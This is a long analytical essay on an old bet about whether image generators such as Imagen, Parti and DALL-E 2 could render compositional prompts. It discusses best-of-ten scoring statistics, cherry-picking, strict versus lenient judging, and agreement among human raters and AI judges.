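Saharia and colleagues trained a series of image networks that differed only in their text encoders, which ranged from a small T5 to T5-XXL. Larger encoders generally produced better images that matched their captions more closely. Enlarging the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also helped, but less.

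This is the paper's best support for Alexander's view, but the researchers measured how well pictures fitted their captions with an automatic score from CLIP. CLIP often misses swapped attributes, so a higher score is little evidence of better binding. By the automatic scores, T5-XXL was no better than CLIP's own text encoder. The difference appeared only when people compared pictures on DrawBench, where they judged that the pictures made with T5-XXL matched their captions better in all 11 categories. Even that doesn't isolate the effect of size, because T5-XXL is much larger than CLIP's encoder and was also trained on different data with a different method.

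Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained 27 models based on Stable Diffusion's design, varying only the text encoder and how the image network used it. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how well the models' pictures matched 1,600 compositional prompts. The average score was 0.741 with T5-XXL and 0.622 with a CLIP encoder, which supports Google's choice of T5-XXL.

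Size helped here too, but other factors mattered at least as much. Gemma 2, a Google language model, scored 0.640 with 2 billion parameters and 0.710 with 9 billion, but even the larger version scored below T5-XXL, which is about half its size. Averaging the output of all layers, instead of using only the last, raised the score of another language model, Mistral-7B, from 0.675 to 0.769. This gain was larger than Gemma's and didn't require a bigger encoder. The researchers also found that the strength of guidance could affect the score more than the choice of encoder.

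A larger text encoder seems to reduce some errors more than others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained smaller encoders to replace T5-XXL in Flux, a more recent image model. With the smallest, which had 60 million parameters, the score for giving objects the right colours fell from 79.1 to 72.6, the score for shapes from 57.2 to 39.6, and the score for placing objects correctly, which was already low, from 27.2 to 25.3. The small encoders learned to imitate the large one's effect on Flux, so a model built around a small encoder from the start might do worse. Still, the large encoder seems to have helped more with attributes than with relations, and Alexander's prompts needed both.

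The wording of training captions also matters. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), researchers trained an image model on structured descriptions that included what was in each picture and where, and used a language model to expand users' requests into the same form. The combined system beat every openly available model in the comparison on nearly all the compositional tests.

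In June, Alexander predicted that a larger model of the same kind would succeed. Imagen doesn't test that prediction, because it also replaced CLIP. In September, he claimed only that scale and normal progress were enough to produce gains. Imagen fits that claim well, since swapping one text encoder for another is normal progress. It also counts somewhat against Vitor, because Google improved on DALL-E 2 without deliberately building in the world model that he thought such scenes required.

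### Parti, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters

Parti, the other unreleased Google model that Alexander tried, comes closer to a test of size alone. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described it in June, the month of the bet. Parti is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It represents a picture as 1,024 symbols from a vocabulary of 8,192 and predicts them one after another, much as a translation program produces a sentence.

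The researchers trained Parti in four sizes on the same data. They measured picture quality by FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better. It improved at every step, but by less at the last:

| Parameters | FID |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

FID is a poor measure of whether a picture fits its prompt, so the researchers also had people compare the two largest versions on about 1,600 prompts. The raters judged the 20-billion-parameter version the better match for 62.7% of the prompts. Like the DrawBench results, this figure measures which version people preferred, not how often either version followed the prompt correctly.

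Yu and colleagues were unusually open about what the largest version still got wrong. It was fairly good at placing one object above another, but whether it put something on the left or the right was "usually random". Colours spread from one object to another. It could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but almost always failed when a prompt gave numbers for several kinds. For the prompt "two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls", it got numbers and positions wrong and made some baseballs yellow. It also had trouble putting a horse on an astronaut. The researchers had some success when they replaced "riding" with a description of a horse sitting on the astronaut's shoulders, but most of those pictures had errors too.

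Parti's researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, and the model also produced good pictures for many of the prompts. They did not measure how often each error occurred at each model size. Alexander could therefore point to steady improvement with little change in design, while Marcus could point to familiar errors that remained after the model had grown 57-fold. Deciding between them would require knowing how quickly the errors were becoming rarer.

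Parti's results also complicate Imagen's finding about language models. Training Parti's text encoder on general language first helped only marginally. But unlike Imagen's encoder, Parti's kept changing while the model was trained to generate images, and it lost some of its language ability. Larger models did better in both projects, but the results differ on how much learning from text contributed.

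Yu and colleagues contrasted Parti with WordsEye, a 2001 program that parsed a sentence and arranged ready-made 3D objects to match. WordsEye could precisely depict counts, relative sizes and positions, such as a ten-foot-tall cat standing five feet behind a man. It had far less range and visual quality than Parti, but it had the explicit rules for combining things that Marcus thought neural networks lacked. The researchers hoped future models would combine the strengths of both.

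### Telling a yellow sphere from a grey one

The most direct evidence about Imagen's ability to bind attributes came the following year. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, found a way to make an image generator choose between captions. They took a finished picture, added noise, and had the model remove it twice, guided by a different caption each time. If the model restores the picture more accurately with one caption, that caption is its answer. For a picture x, they chose the caption y with the smallest value of

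E[ wₜ · ‖x − x̂(xₜ, y, t)‖² ],

where xₜ is the picture with an amount of noise t, x̂ is the model's attempt to restore it, and wₜ gives more weight to attempts with less noise. The E means an average over many amounts and patterns of noise.

The pictures were computer renderings of two simple objects. In one set of tasks, the captions described both objects and differed only in which object had which property, as in "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" and "a gray sphere and a yellow cube". Guessing would score 50%.

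| Properties to pair | Imagen | Stable Diffusion | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 100% | 85% | 54% |
| Shape and size | 99% | 63% | 52% |
| Colour and size | 86% | 59% | 48% |
| Shape and position | 74% | 49% | 50% |
| Colour and position | 72% | 53% | 49% |
| Size and position | 69% | 54% | 51% |

CLIP performed at chance throughout, although it recognised individual shapes and colours more than 90% of the time. Imagen did better than chance on every pairing and was perfect on shape and colour.

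Imagen did much worse when the captions described only one of the objects. It was right 73% of the time when it had to choose between "a yellow sphere" and "a gray sphere" for a picture that also contained an object of the other colour. It scored 66% when it was given the colour and had to choose the shape. On the other ten tasks of this kind it scored between 48% and 54%, which is about chance. Clark and Jaini noticed that it often chose the colour of the larger object, whatever its shape. They suggest that when a picture is very noisy, a caption that names the colour of a large area helps Imagen restore the picture, even if the caption gives that colour to the wrong object.

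Stable Diffusion scored 85% using a text encoder from CLIP, so that encoder must preserve at least some information about which colour goes with which shape. Koishigarina and colleagues later found the same by other means. The image network can use this information because it attends to the text while generating the image, whereas CLIP only compares two finished embeddings. T5, Imagen's text encoder, may account for some of Imagen's further lead, but the models also differ in size and training data.

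These results are good evidence that image models of 2022 had some ability to bind attributes. But choosing between two captions for a finished picture is easier than drawing the picture, and two plain shapes are much simpler than a llama with a bell on its tail. Imagen's weakest scores were for position, which mattered in several of Alexander's prompts.

### A closed model that struggled with people

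Clark and Jaini could run these tests because they worked at Google DeepMind. Outsiders had no such access to Imagen.

In May 2022, Saharia and colleagues explained why they were not releasing Imagen's code or a public demonstration, though they acknowledged that outside auditing had value. They worried that people would use the model for harassment and misinformation, and that it had absorbed harmful material from its training data. An audit of one of its sources, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team gave these reasons before the dispute over the bet, so Google's secrecy is not in itself a sign that the company was hiding a bad result on Winoground, as Marcus suspected it was.

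The paper also reports "serious limitations" in pictures of people. When raters compared a photograph with Imagen's version of the same scene, they chose Imagen's as more realistic about 39% of the time. Without the prompts that mentioned people, this rose to about 44%. Imagen also tended to give people lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

This matters for the bet because Alexander had to replace the people in his prompts with robots, and argued that Imagen would have drawn a farmer just as well. The COCO ratings slightly support his argument. Imagen scored 91.4 for matching the caption on all the prompts and 92.1 on those without people, so people seem to have made its pictures less realistic but hardly less accurate. However, COCO captions describe ordinary scenes, unlike a prompt for a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral.

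Parti's developers found that a substitution can change the result. They also avoided people, and often used animals instead. Bears, wombats and raccoons worked more reliably than geckos, insects and fish, probably because their paws are more like hands and cartoons often show them behaving like people. A robot may likewise have been easier or harder for Imagen to draw than a farmer.

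## How many tries should count

In September 2022, Marcus complained that allowing ten tries at each prompt made success unfairly easy, though he had counted that way himself earlier that year. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave the model fourteen difficult captions and examined the ten images it produced for each, ten being the default. Five of the captions produced at least one completely correct image, but none produced ten.

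They reported both figures because they thought the proper measure depended on how a system is used. An artist who wants one good picture can choose the best of ten or a hundred. But nobody selects the good outputs of a system that controls something dangerous, so in that case "a much higher standard must be applied".

Five captions count as solved if one good image is enough, but DALL-E 2's success rate varied widely among them. It got one image right out of ten for a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a similar blue one, and six out of ten for a couple in evening dress caught in a downpour without umbrellas. Five out of fourteen is also weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary prompts, because Marcus and colleagues wrote the captions to expose weaknesses they suspected, and dropped two after checking how easily an image search could find matching pictures.

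### From one image to three prompts out of five

Alexander's bet also counted a prompt as passed if one image in ten was right, and it required three passes out of five. Suppose that each image has the same chance p of meeting every condition in its prompt, and that one image's success or failure has no bearing on the next. An image then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n images fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of passing the prompt is therefore

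q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of passing at least three prompts is the sum of the chances of passing exactly three, exactly four and all five:

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four prompts the model passes.

| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing a prompt in ten tries | Chance of winning with ten tries per prompt | Chance of winning with one try per prompt |
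|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

With one try per prompt, a model needs to be right half the time to have an even chance of winning. With ten tries, it needs to be right only 6.7% of the time, or about one image in fifteen.

The odds of passing also climb steeply as a model improves. A model whose success rate per try rises from 2% to 10% goes from almost certainly failing the test to probably passing it, though nine out of ten tries still fail. If Imagen had passed three prompts where DALL-E 2 passed none, as Alexander believed, an improvement of that size could have explained it.

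### Why the real odds differ

It is fairly safe to treat images of the same prompt as independent, since a diffusion model starts each one from fresh random noise. But assuming that every prompt is equally hard is risky, because DALL-E 2's results varied widely between Conwell and Ullman's prompts. Results for the fourteen captions varied widely too. If those captions had all been equally hard, five passes would imply that about 4% of images were right, and the chance of getting six right out of ten for any one caption would be about one in a million.

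A much larger test, with prompts that put one object above, below, to the left or to the right of another, provides better evidence. *InfSplign* (Rastegar, Chatalbasheva and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Stable Diffusion, making four images for each prompt, got 18.8% of all images right. If every prompt had been equally hard, it should have got at least one image right for 56.5% of the prompts and all four right for 0.13%. The actual figures were 46.6% and 1.63%, because the successes were concentrated on the easier prompts.

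The bet is generally harder to win when a model's correct images are concentrated on a few prompts, because a second good image of the same scene does not help. For example, a model that is right 25% of the time on two of the five prompts and never on the other three has an average of 10%. The table gives a 77% chance of winning at that average, but this model cannot win because it never gets a third prompt right.

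Ten images are also too few to establish a model's success rate. One correct image out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45% (a 95% confidence interval). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of language models, uses the approximation that no successes in K tries still allows a true rate of up to about 3/K. This approximation is meant for large K, and the exact limit for ten tries is 26%. So when DALL-E 2 failed one of Alexander's prompts ten times, its true success rate on that prompt might still have been about 25%. Its failure on all five prompts is more informative, since fifty images without a success put its average rate below about 6%.

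Someone who has more than ten images can estimate the best-of-ten result without relying on the luck of a single batch. Researchers who test language models call this kind of measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate for N tries with c successes:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is the share of all possible sets of k tries that contain at least one success. If two images out of eighteen are right, for example, 82% of the possible sets of ten include at least one of them.

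### Agreed tries and hidden ones

This doesn't make the bet unfair, because Vitor knew that the model would get ten tries and could have worked out the odds before he accepted. The generous rule is a problem only if someone interprets the result as if the rule had been strict.

Cherry-picking is different because the reader doesn't know how many tries there were. A model that is right 1% of the time will probably produce a correct image within 69 tries, and almost certainly within 300. So a single good picture, without the number of tries, shows only that the model's chance of success is above zero.

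Changing the prompt until something works is harder to detect. Yu and colleagues openly described doing this with Parti. In a process they called "growing the cherry tree", they tried an idea, looked at the results, reworded the prompt and tried again. Many of the pictures they displayed were made this way. In one example, they described a sloth and a van separately, in more and more detail, and then combined the two descriptions. Parti had trouble putting the sloth in front of a van with a cityscape painted on it. Moving the van to the start of the prompt didn't solve the problem. They solved it by replacing the cityscape with flowers, which changed the task.

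Full reporting makes such changes much less of a problem. Marcus and colleagues reran the umbrella caption as an oil painting, because OpenAI did not allow them to publish realistic pictures of people, and got five correct images. A third run, with a caption they forgot to record but believed was nearly identical, produced two. Someone who saw only the first or only the third run would get a rather different impression of DALL-E 2.

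A tester can also keep testing until the result is favourable. Alexander avoided the simplest form of this by refusing to count Parti's eleventh image. But, as Marcus pointed out, testing several models gave him several chances to win. If each image from the four models had a 5% chance of being right, each model would have a 32% chance of passing three prompts, and there would be about a 79% chance that at least one model would pass.

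Claiming the win early had a similar effect. If Imagen had failed in September 2022, Alexander would have lost nothing and could have tried again with the next model. An early success doesn't settle the matter, even though models don't get worse, because a lucky batch may not repeat. A model that is right 10% of the time and passes three prompts once has a 23% chance of failing if the same test is run again.

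### When another model chooses the picture

Developers often generate many images and have a second model choose among them. For the results in their paper, Yu and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with Parti and used another Google model to rank them by how well they matched the text. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the paper on the first DALL-E, OpenAI generated 512 images per caption and ranked them with CLIP unless otherwise stated. Image quality scores rose with more candidates, but the gains tapered off after 32.

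Treating such a system's 512 tries as one seems a fair way to test the whole system, though it is a weaker test of the image generator alone. The user sees only one picture, and nobody who knows what it should look like has helped choose it. Marcus's comparison with an exam doesn't quite fit, because the system is more like a pupil who writes several drafts and hands in one.

The system gets the full benefit of its extra tries only if the second model recognises a correct picture. Parti's could recognise one for easy prompts. When the researchers asked for five red apples, the six top-ranked images all had five. When they asked for ten, only one of the top eight had ten, and the top-ranked image had eight. When they asked for a plate without bananas, the few images with none ranked near the bottom. CLIP, which ranked DALL-E's images, would often have missed swapped attributes.

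Tests of more recent models show how much these extra tries help. One useful test is *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which picks an object at random and adds between one and seven further requirements, such as a colour, a texture, a style, a second object or a position. A language model turns the list into a prompt. An image counts only if it includes the object and meets every added requirement, so the easiest prompts have two conditions and the hardest have eight. Some requirements are harder than others. With just one added, DALL-E 3 got every colour right but only 61% of the positions.

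Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, tested GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a random subset of ConceptMix prompts. They generated 12 images for each prompt, used one of Google's Gemini models to choose the best, and used a stronger one to judge it. The chosen image was fully correct for 94.2% of the easiest prompts but only 51.3% of the hardest. The first Gemini model may have passed over correct images, so 51.3% is a minimum for how often GPT-Image-1 could produce a correct image for the hardest prompts in 12 tries. By a rough count, Alexander's prompts have six or seven conditions each. GPT-Image-1 scored about 70% on ConceptMix prompts with that many conditions, and a model that passes each prompt 70% of the time would win a bet like his about 84% of the time.

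They also varied the number of images generated by Qwen-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for prompts with six to eight conditions. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-image score if all the prompts are equally hard and the choice is perfect.

| Images per prompt | Chosen image fully correct | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3% | 32.3% |
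| 2 | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 79.0% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 95.6% |
| 16 | 52.1% | 99.8% |

Sixteen tries helped far less than the formula predicts. Some prompts were probably so hard that more tries made little difference, and the Gemini model must sometimes have passed over a correct image. The results don't show how much each contributed. Either way, a model that is right a third of the time won't necessarily be right almost always when it gets sixteen tries.

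Jaiswal and colleagues got better results from the same amount of computation by correcting images instead of starting over. A language model compared each picture with the prompt, then either gave an image editor instructions for fixing it or went back to an earlier version. With one original image and 15 rounds of this, the score was 69.2%. The bet's terms did not cover such a system, and it isn't obvious how a best-of-ten rule should treat it, since it outputs a single picture but may have made and rejected a dozen others along the way.

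### Does one success in ten show the ability?

Alexander's rule is defensible. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which studies how training changes language models, distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer on one attempt, from capability, which requires only that the model can produce a correct answer. It usually sets the threshold for capability at a chance between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The bet was stricter, because a model that gets one image in a hundred right would pass a given prompt less than 10% of the time.

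The same distinction applies to people. A basketball player who makes a difficult shot one time in ten can't make it reliably, but can do something most people can't. If Vitor was right that such scenes need a kind of understanding DALL-E 2 lacked altogether, even an occasional success needs explaining.

Some successes are due to chance. *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023) reports that when prompts placed one object above, below, or to the left or right of another, both objects appeared in 63.9% of DALL-E 2's images. When both appeared, they were in the right arrangement 59.3% of the time. A model that ignored the stated relation would get the arrangement right about half the time, since the only alternative to left is right and the only alternative to above is below. The stated relation therefore had little effect on how DALL-E 2 arranged the objects. With ten tries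 and equally hard prompts, DALL-E 2 would still pass 99% of them, while a model that drew the same objects but ignored the relation would pass 98%, so best-of-ten scoring would barely distinguish the two.

This applies to some of the bet's prompts more than others. A bell could go in many places other than a llama's tail, so a model is unlikely to put it there by accident. But hats go on heads, and the cat prompt calls for a picture with only two heads. A model that chose between them at random each time would have a 99.9% chance of putting the hat on the cat at least once in ten tries, though it would still have to get the rest of the scene right.

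But Imagen did better than one in ten on that prompt. Most of Surge's raters accepted three of the four cat pictures that Alexander published, so Imagen was right at least three times out of ten, even if all six unpublished pictures were wrong. DALL-E 2 got none right, so this is decent evidence of a real improvement on this prompt. All ten pictures would have been better evidence, because they would have shown how reliable Imagen was.

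Researchers who work on language models have had a similar argument about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows mathematically that as k grows, the measure depends more on whether a model can solve a problem at all and less on how reliably it does so. It can rank a model above one that reliably solves more problems. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that too many tries give faulty reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. It recommends between 2 and 32 tries, a range that includes the bet's ten. But the right number depends on how easy it is to succeed by luck, and ten is too many for a choice between left and right.

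Alexander could reply that he was betting on a trend, and that a model that succeeds occasionally today will succeed regularly after more training. That often happens, and the gap between one try and several can show developers where more training might help. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that a score from repeated tries neither predicts what a model will achieve after more training nor sets a limit on it. Showing the trend requires separate evidence, such as success rates for several successive models on the same prompts.

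A fairly simple change to the test would have removed much of the luck. Alexander could have paired the prompt for a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat with one for a man wearing a top hat looking at a cat, and counted the correct images for both. A model that follows the wording will put the hat on the cat for the first prompt and on the man for the second. If it places the hat by chance, the cat will wear it about as often in both sets, however many tries the model gets. Alexander's five prompts included no such pair.

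## When a nearly right image counts as correct

The bet's terms required a scene "correct in every particular", so an image with one wrong detail fails. But the terms don't specify how closely a detail must match the prompt, and much of the argument in September 2022 was about that.

### Six questions about a farmer

Researchers often split a prompt into separate conditions and check each one. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a widely used test of image models, checks the prompt's objects, their properties and their relations. An image counts as correct only if it gets all of them right.

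Alexander's farmer prompt, which asks for pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, splits into six yes-or-no questions. The table applies them to a hypothetical picture of a man in overalls holding a reddish-orange basketball in front of tall pointed windows.

| Question | Kind of condition | Lenient answer | Strict answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a farmer? | Object | Yes | Yes |
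| Is there a basketball? | Object | Yes | Yes |
| Is the ball red? | Attribute | Yes, it is reddish | No, it is orange |
| Is the farmer holding the ball? | Relation | Yes | Yes |
| Is the farmer in a cathedral? | Setting | Yes, the windows suggest one | No, it could be any church |
| Is it pixel art? | Style | Yes | Yes |

The lenient judge passes the picture and the strict judge fails it, though both see the same things and require all six conditions. They differ only in how close a match they demand, but small differences add up across six conditions. Suppose each condition is doubtful in one picture out of ten, independently of the others, and clearly met in the rest. A judge who always gives the benefit of the doubt will pass every picture, while one who never does will pass only 53%.

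A judge can also be lenient by giving credit for the share of conditions a picture meets. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people check pictures by eight models against a list of conditions. Each prompt had three to ten conditions. The best result came from Qwen-Image, using prompts that a language model had expanded. It met 85.3% of the conditions but got only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. Someone who saw only the first score might not guess that the model failed nearly two prompts in three. If every condition had an independent 85.3% chance of being met, about 38% of the prompts would come out entirely right, so most of the gap between the scores comes from requiring a picture to meet several conditions at once.

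Partial credit is especially misleading when the errors are in the relations between objects. For reversed prompts such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger", Fu and colleagues examined the DALL-E 3 pictures that fewer than a fifth of their raters had accepted. In the vast majority of errors, the relation was wrong or the two parties had swapped roles. A judge who checked only for a rabbit and a tiger would have missed these errors.

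### Ambiguous details

People can reasonably disagree about what some details in a picture are, such as the round object that Alexander took for the llama's bell. Researchers try to settle such cases in advance by avoiding prompts that produce them or by writing rules for judging them.

Ghosh and colleagues left grey out of their prompts because grey objects tend to look almost black or white. They also allowed extra objects, so a picture of three books and two laptops satisfies "a photo of a book and a laptop".

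For a new study of the same prompts, Kamath and colleagues gave raters several pages of instructions. Under these rules, a burger counts as a sandwich, and "left" and "right" are from the viewer's perspective. One object is "above" another if it is higher in the scene or just higher in the picture. An apple that could be a very dark purple counts as black if it seems to be reflecting purple surroundings. Raters judge the quality of the drawing separately, so a picture of two dogs still matches "two dogs" even if one of them has two faces.

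Other rules might have been just as reasonable, but writing the rules down beforehand prevents anyone from choosing one that favours a particular picture. A rule about shades of red would have been useful for the bet, since basketballs are usually orange and a model that drifts towards the usual colour will produce shades between red and orange that people argue about.

No set of rules can cover every case. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) found that when a prompt was hard to judge, ratings could change with how raters were asked. One such prompt was "a futuristic sculpture", and what looks futuristic is a matter of opinion. Another named Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that some raters may not know. Whether a figure looks like a "farmer" is also slightly a matter of opinion, because farmers have no uniform.

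### Missing details

A rule about what cathedrals look like doesn't help in judging a picture where nothing could be a cathedral. That picture is missing a detail, and under the bet's terms one missing detail was enough to fail it.

It can be difficult to tell whether a detail is missing or just hard to see. Kamath and colleagues told raters to accept a partly hidden object if they could identify it clearly and unambiguously. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that generates a picture, checks it against a list of conditions and tries to correct any errors. Its checker can answer "satisfied", "violated" or "uncertain", and an uncertain condition normally counts as unmet. Counting uncertain details as unmet seems the natural way to read "correct in every particular", and it would have failed the llama picture unless the bell was clearly a bell and clearly on the tail.

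Knowing the prompt can also lead people to see things that aren't there. To reduce this risk, Ghosh and colleagues asked raters to list every object they saw before answering any other questions. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) told its raters to describe the picture to themselves and then compare that description with the text. Surge had gone further by hiding the prompts, so it could miss details that raters saw but didn't mention. Asking for a description first and then checking each condition avoids most of that problem.

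### Changed prompts

Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander asked for robots instead. This raises a different question from the first two, because a picture can match the new prompt perfectly and still not be the picture the bettors agreed on.

In Alexander's favour, his prompts were hard mainly because the image had to show who had what, and where. A robot can ride a llama, look at a cat or hold a basketball, so replacing a person with a robot keeps those relations. Fu and colleagues made similar substitutions because, like Conwell and Ullman before them, they had to get around OpenAI's content filter. They changed "a man hindering a man" to "a man hindering a robot", and "a child pulling a box" to "a robot pulling a car".

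But a substitution can make a prompt easier or harder even if the grammar stays the same. Fu and colleagues also changed "a monkey touching an iguana" to "a monkey touching a teacup". On average, only 11% of Conwell and Ullman's raters had accepted DALL-E 2's pictures for the iguana prompt, so a better score with the teacup might reflect an easier prompt rather than a better model. Fu and colleagues seem to have excluded the changed prompts from their statistical comparison of the two models, since it covers 50 prompts, the same number they had left unchanged.

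Replacing people with robots probably affected some of Alexander's prompts more than others. Pictures of men in top hats are common, so a model given the original cat prompt could put the hat on the man instead of the cat. Robots in top hats are much rarer, so the change may have made that prompt easier. It may have made the farmer prompt harder, as Alexander argued, because Imagen had to combine a robot with a farmer. It also introduced an ambiguity, since nobody had agreed on what a robot farmer should look like.

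Someone could measure the effect of replacing people with robots by running both versions of each prompt on a model that generates images of people. If the success rates were similar, the robot pictures would be good evidence about what Imagen could do.

The pictures still wouldn't settle the bet, which was about particular prompts. Vitor didn't have to accept others, even equally hard ones, and Alexander had until June 2025 to find a model that would draw people. Substituting prompts without Vitor's consent is a good reason to reject Alexander's claim to have won under the terms, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the pictures as evidence of progress.

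### How often people agree

Even with simple prompts and careful instructions, people disagree about a fair number of images. Ghosh and colleagues had five people judge each of 1,200 images, and all five agreed on 860 of them. Pairs of raters agreed 88% of the time overall, and about 80% when the prompt specified the objects' positions. In Kamath and colleagues' study of the same prompts, all three raters agreed on 85.1% of the images.

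DrawBench, the set of prompts Google wrote to test Imagen, is closer to the bet in difficulty. In *What You See is What You Read?*, the raters all agreed on 76% of the DrawBench items, the lowest figure for any of the paper's datasets. Unanimity is harder to reach with more raters, so these percentages aren't directly comparable.

Saharia and colleagues asked raters whether a caption fitted its picture, with "yes", "somewhat" and "no" as the possible answers. Even real photographs averaged only 91.9 out of 100, although the researchers used only raters who had answered at least 80% of a set of control questions correctly. If every lost point came from a "somewhat", which scored 50, about 16% of the answers were "somewhat". A rule that required every rater to accept a picture would therefore be too strict, at least with a large panel.

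A middle answer lets raters express doubt, but it doesn't settle a bet. An average of 50 could mean that everyone answered "somewhat" or that half answered "yes" and half "no". Either way, the bettors would need to agree on a passing score.

Fu and colleagues measured agreement differently. They repeatedly divided their raters into two random groups and compared the groups' average ratings of each DALL-E 3 picture. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. This is strong agreement, but it is between averages, which smooth out individual differences. A standard formula relates the correlation r₁ between two individual raters to the correlation between the averages of two groups of k raters:

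rₖ = k · r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · r₁).

The main experiment used answers from 30 people, so each group would have had 15. Setting k to 15 and rₖ to 0.91 gives an r₁ of about 0.4. Two individuals would therefore often disagree about how to rank the pictures, even though two groups of 15 would rank them in nearly the same order.

This is a reason to prefer a panel to a single judge, even a neutral one. The bet's terms named Gwern to decide any disagreement. Gwern had no money at stake, but the decision would still have depended on how one person interpreted an ambiguous detail, such as a round object near a llama.

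### AI models as judges

Fu and colleagues also had five AI models rate how well the pictures matched their prompts. The models' scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.56 with the average human ratings, and the researchers concluded that such models could not reliably replace human raters.

The gap between those figures and 0.91 makes the models look worse than they were, because it compares single models with groups of people. By the same reasoning as before, one person's answers would correlate at about 0.6 with the average of the other 29. This is a rough estimate, partly because the people answered yes or no while the models gave scores from 0 to 10. It suggests the best models were somewhat worse judges than a typical participant.

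Automatic scoring can also be too strict. GenEval's scorer uses a program trained on ordinary photographs to find the objects in a picture. Kamath and colleagues found that it had become less accurate as image models changed. The scorer gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave the same pictures 93.1%. In one case it labelled a correctly placed toothbrush above a bus as a bird, probably because its training photographs showed birds in the sky and toothbrushes in bathrooms.

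Mun and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by asking GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to review 227 of their system's pictures that GenEval's scorer had rejected. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them, or 84%. This isn't the scorer's general error rate, because it covers only rejected pictures from one system. Reviewing only rejections can raise a score but not lower it, because any pictures the scorer wrongly accepted go unexamined. GPT-5.5 may also have been too lenient. When a prompt asked for a red apple, it accepted a picture of an apple that the scorer had classified as pink. The human ratings collected by Kamath and colleagues are better evidence that the scorer was too strict.

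Actions seem especially difficult for automatic judges. When Kamath and colleagues used a model from Alibaba to check for actions such as chasing and jumping over, it gave an average score of 31.4, while people gave 65.0. Riding, holding and looking, which Alexander's prompts required, might cause similar trouble. How the question is asked also matters. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a model asked directly about details that required careful checking agreed with the majority of three people on only 80 of 117 questions.

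### When one of the bettors is the judge

Alexander had written the prompts, knew which model had made each picture and stood to win the bet. He published the pictures, which let others check his judgment, but he had announced the result first. Even an honest judge in that position can be a little too generous, and ten pictures per prompt give him many chances to wrongly accept one.

Suppose a model never draws any of the scenes correctly, and a judge wrongly accepts one picture in twenty. The model will then win a bet like Alexander's 32% of the time, just as if it really drew one picture in twenty correctly. If three such judges decide by majority vote, and their mistakes are independent, the model will win only about 0.3% of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because judges tend to make the same mistakes about ambiguous pictures.

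More judges won't help if they all favour the same side. Blind rating addresses this by hiding who or what made each picture. Mun and colleagues showed 25 volunteers pairs of pictures made from DrawBench prompts, one by EPIC and one by another method. They hid the methods' names and randomised which picture appeared on which side. Three people judged each pair, answering separately which picture looked better and which fitted the prompt better. A tie counted as half a win for each method.

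EPIC's pictures scored higher on an automatic measure of how well they matched the prompt than those its image generator made in a single attempt, 0.896 to 0.856. The volunteers judged EPIC's pictures the better match 54.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The improvement may be real but too small for this study to confirm, or the automatic score may have overstated it.

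Blind rating would have made it harder to apply different standards to different models, as Alexander did with the farmer pictures. But to settle the bet, raters would have needed to judge each picture against the prompt instead of choosing between two pictures.

Published research doesn't always meet these standards either. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed recent papers and found problems with the reliability and transparency of their human ratings.

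The bet would also have needed a rule for ties. Five of Surge's ten raters accepted the best llama picture, so under majority voting Alexander would have had two successes if ties counted in his favor and one if they didn't. An eleventh rater would have broken the tie, but the result would have meant little, because five out of ten is compatible with anything from 19% to 81% of all such raters accepting the picture (a 95% confidence interval). *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) uses a more useful procedure. Three people score each picture on a five-point scale, and if their scores differ by two points or more, the picture gets more ratings. The final score averages three to six ratings.

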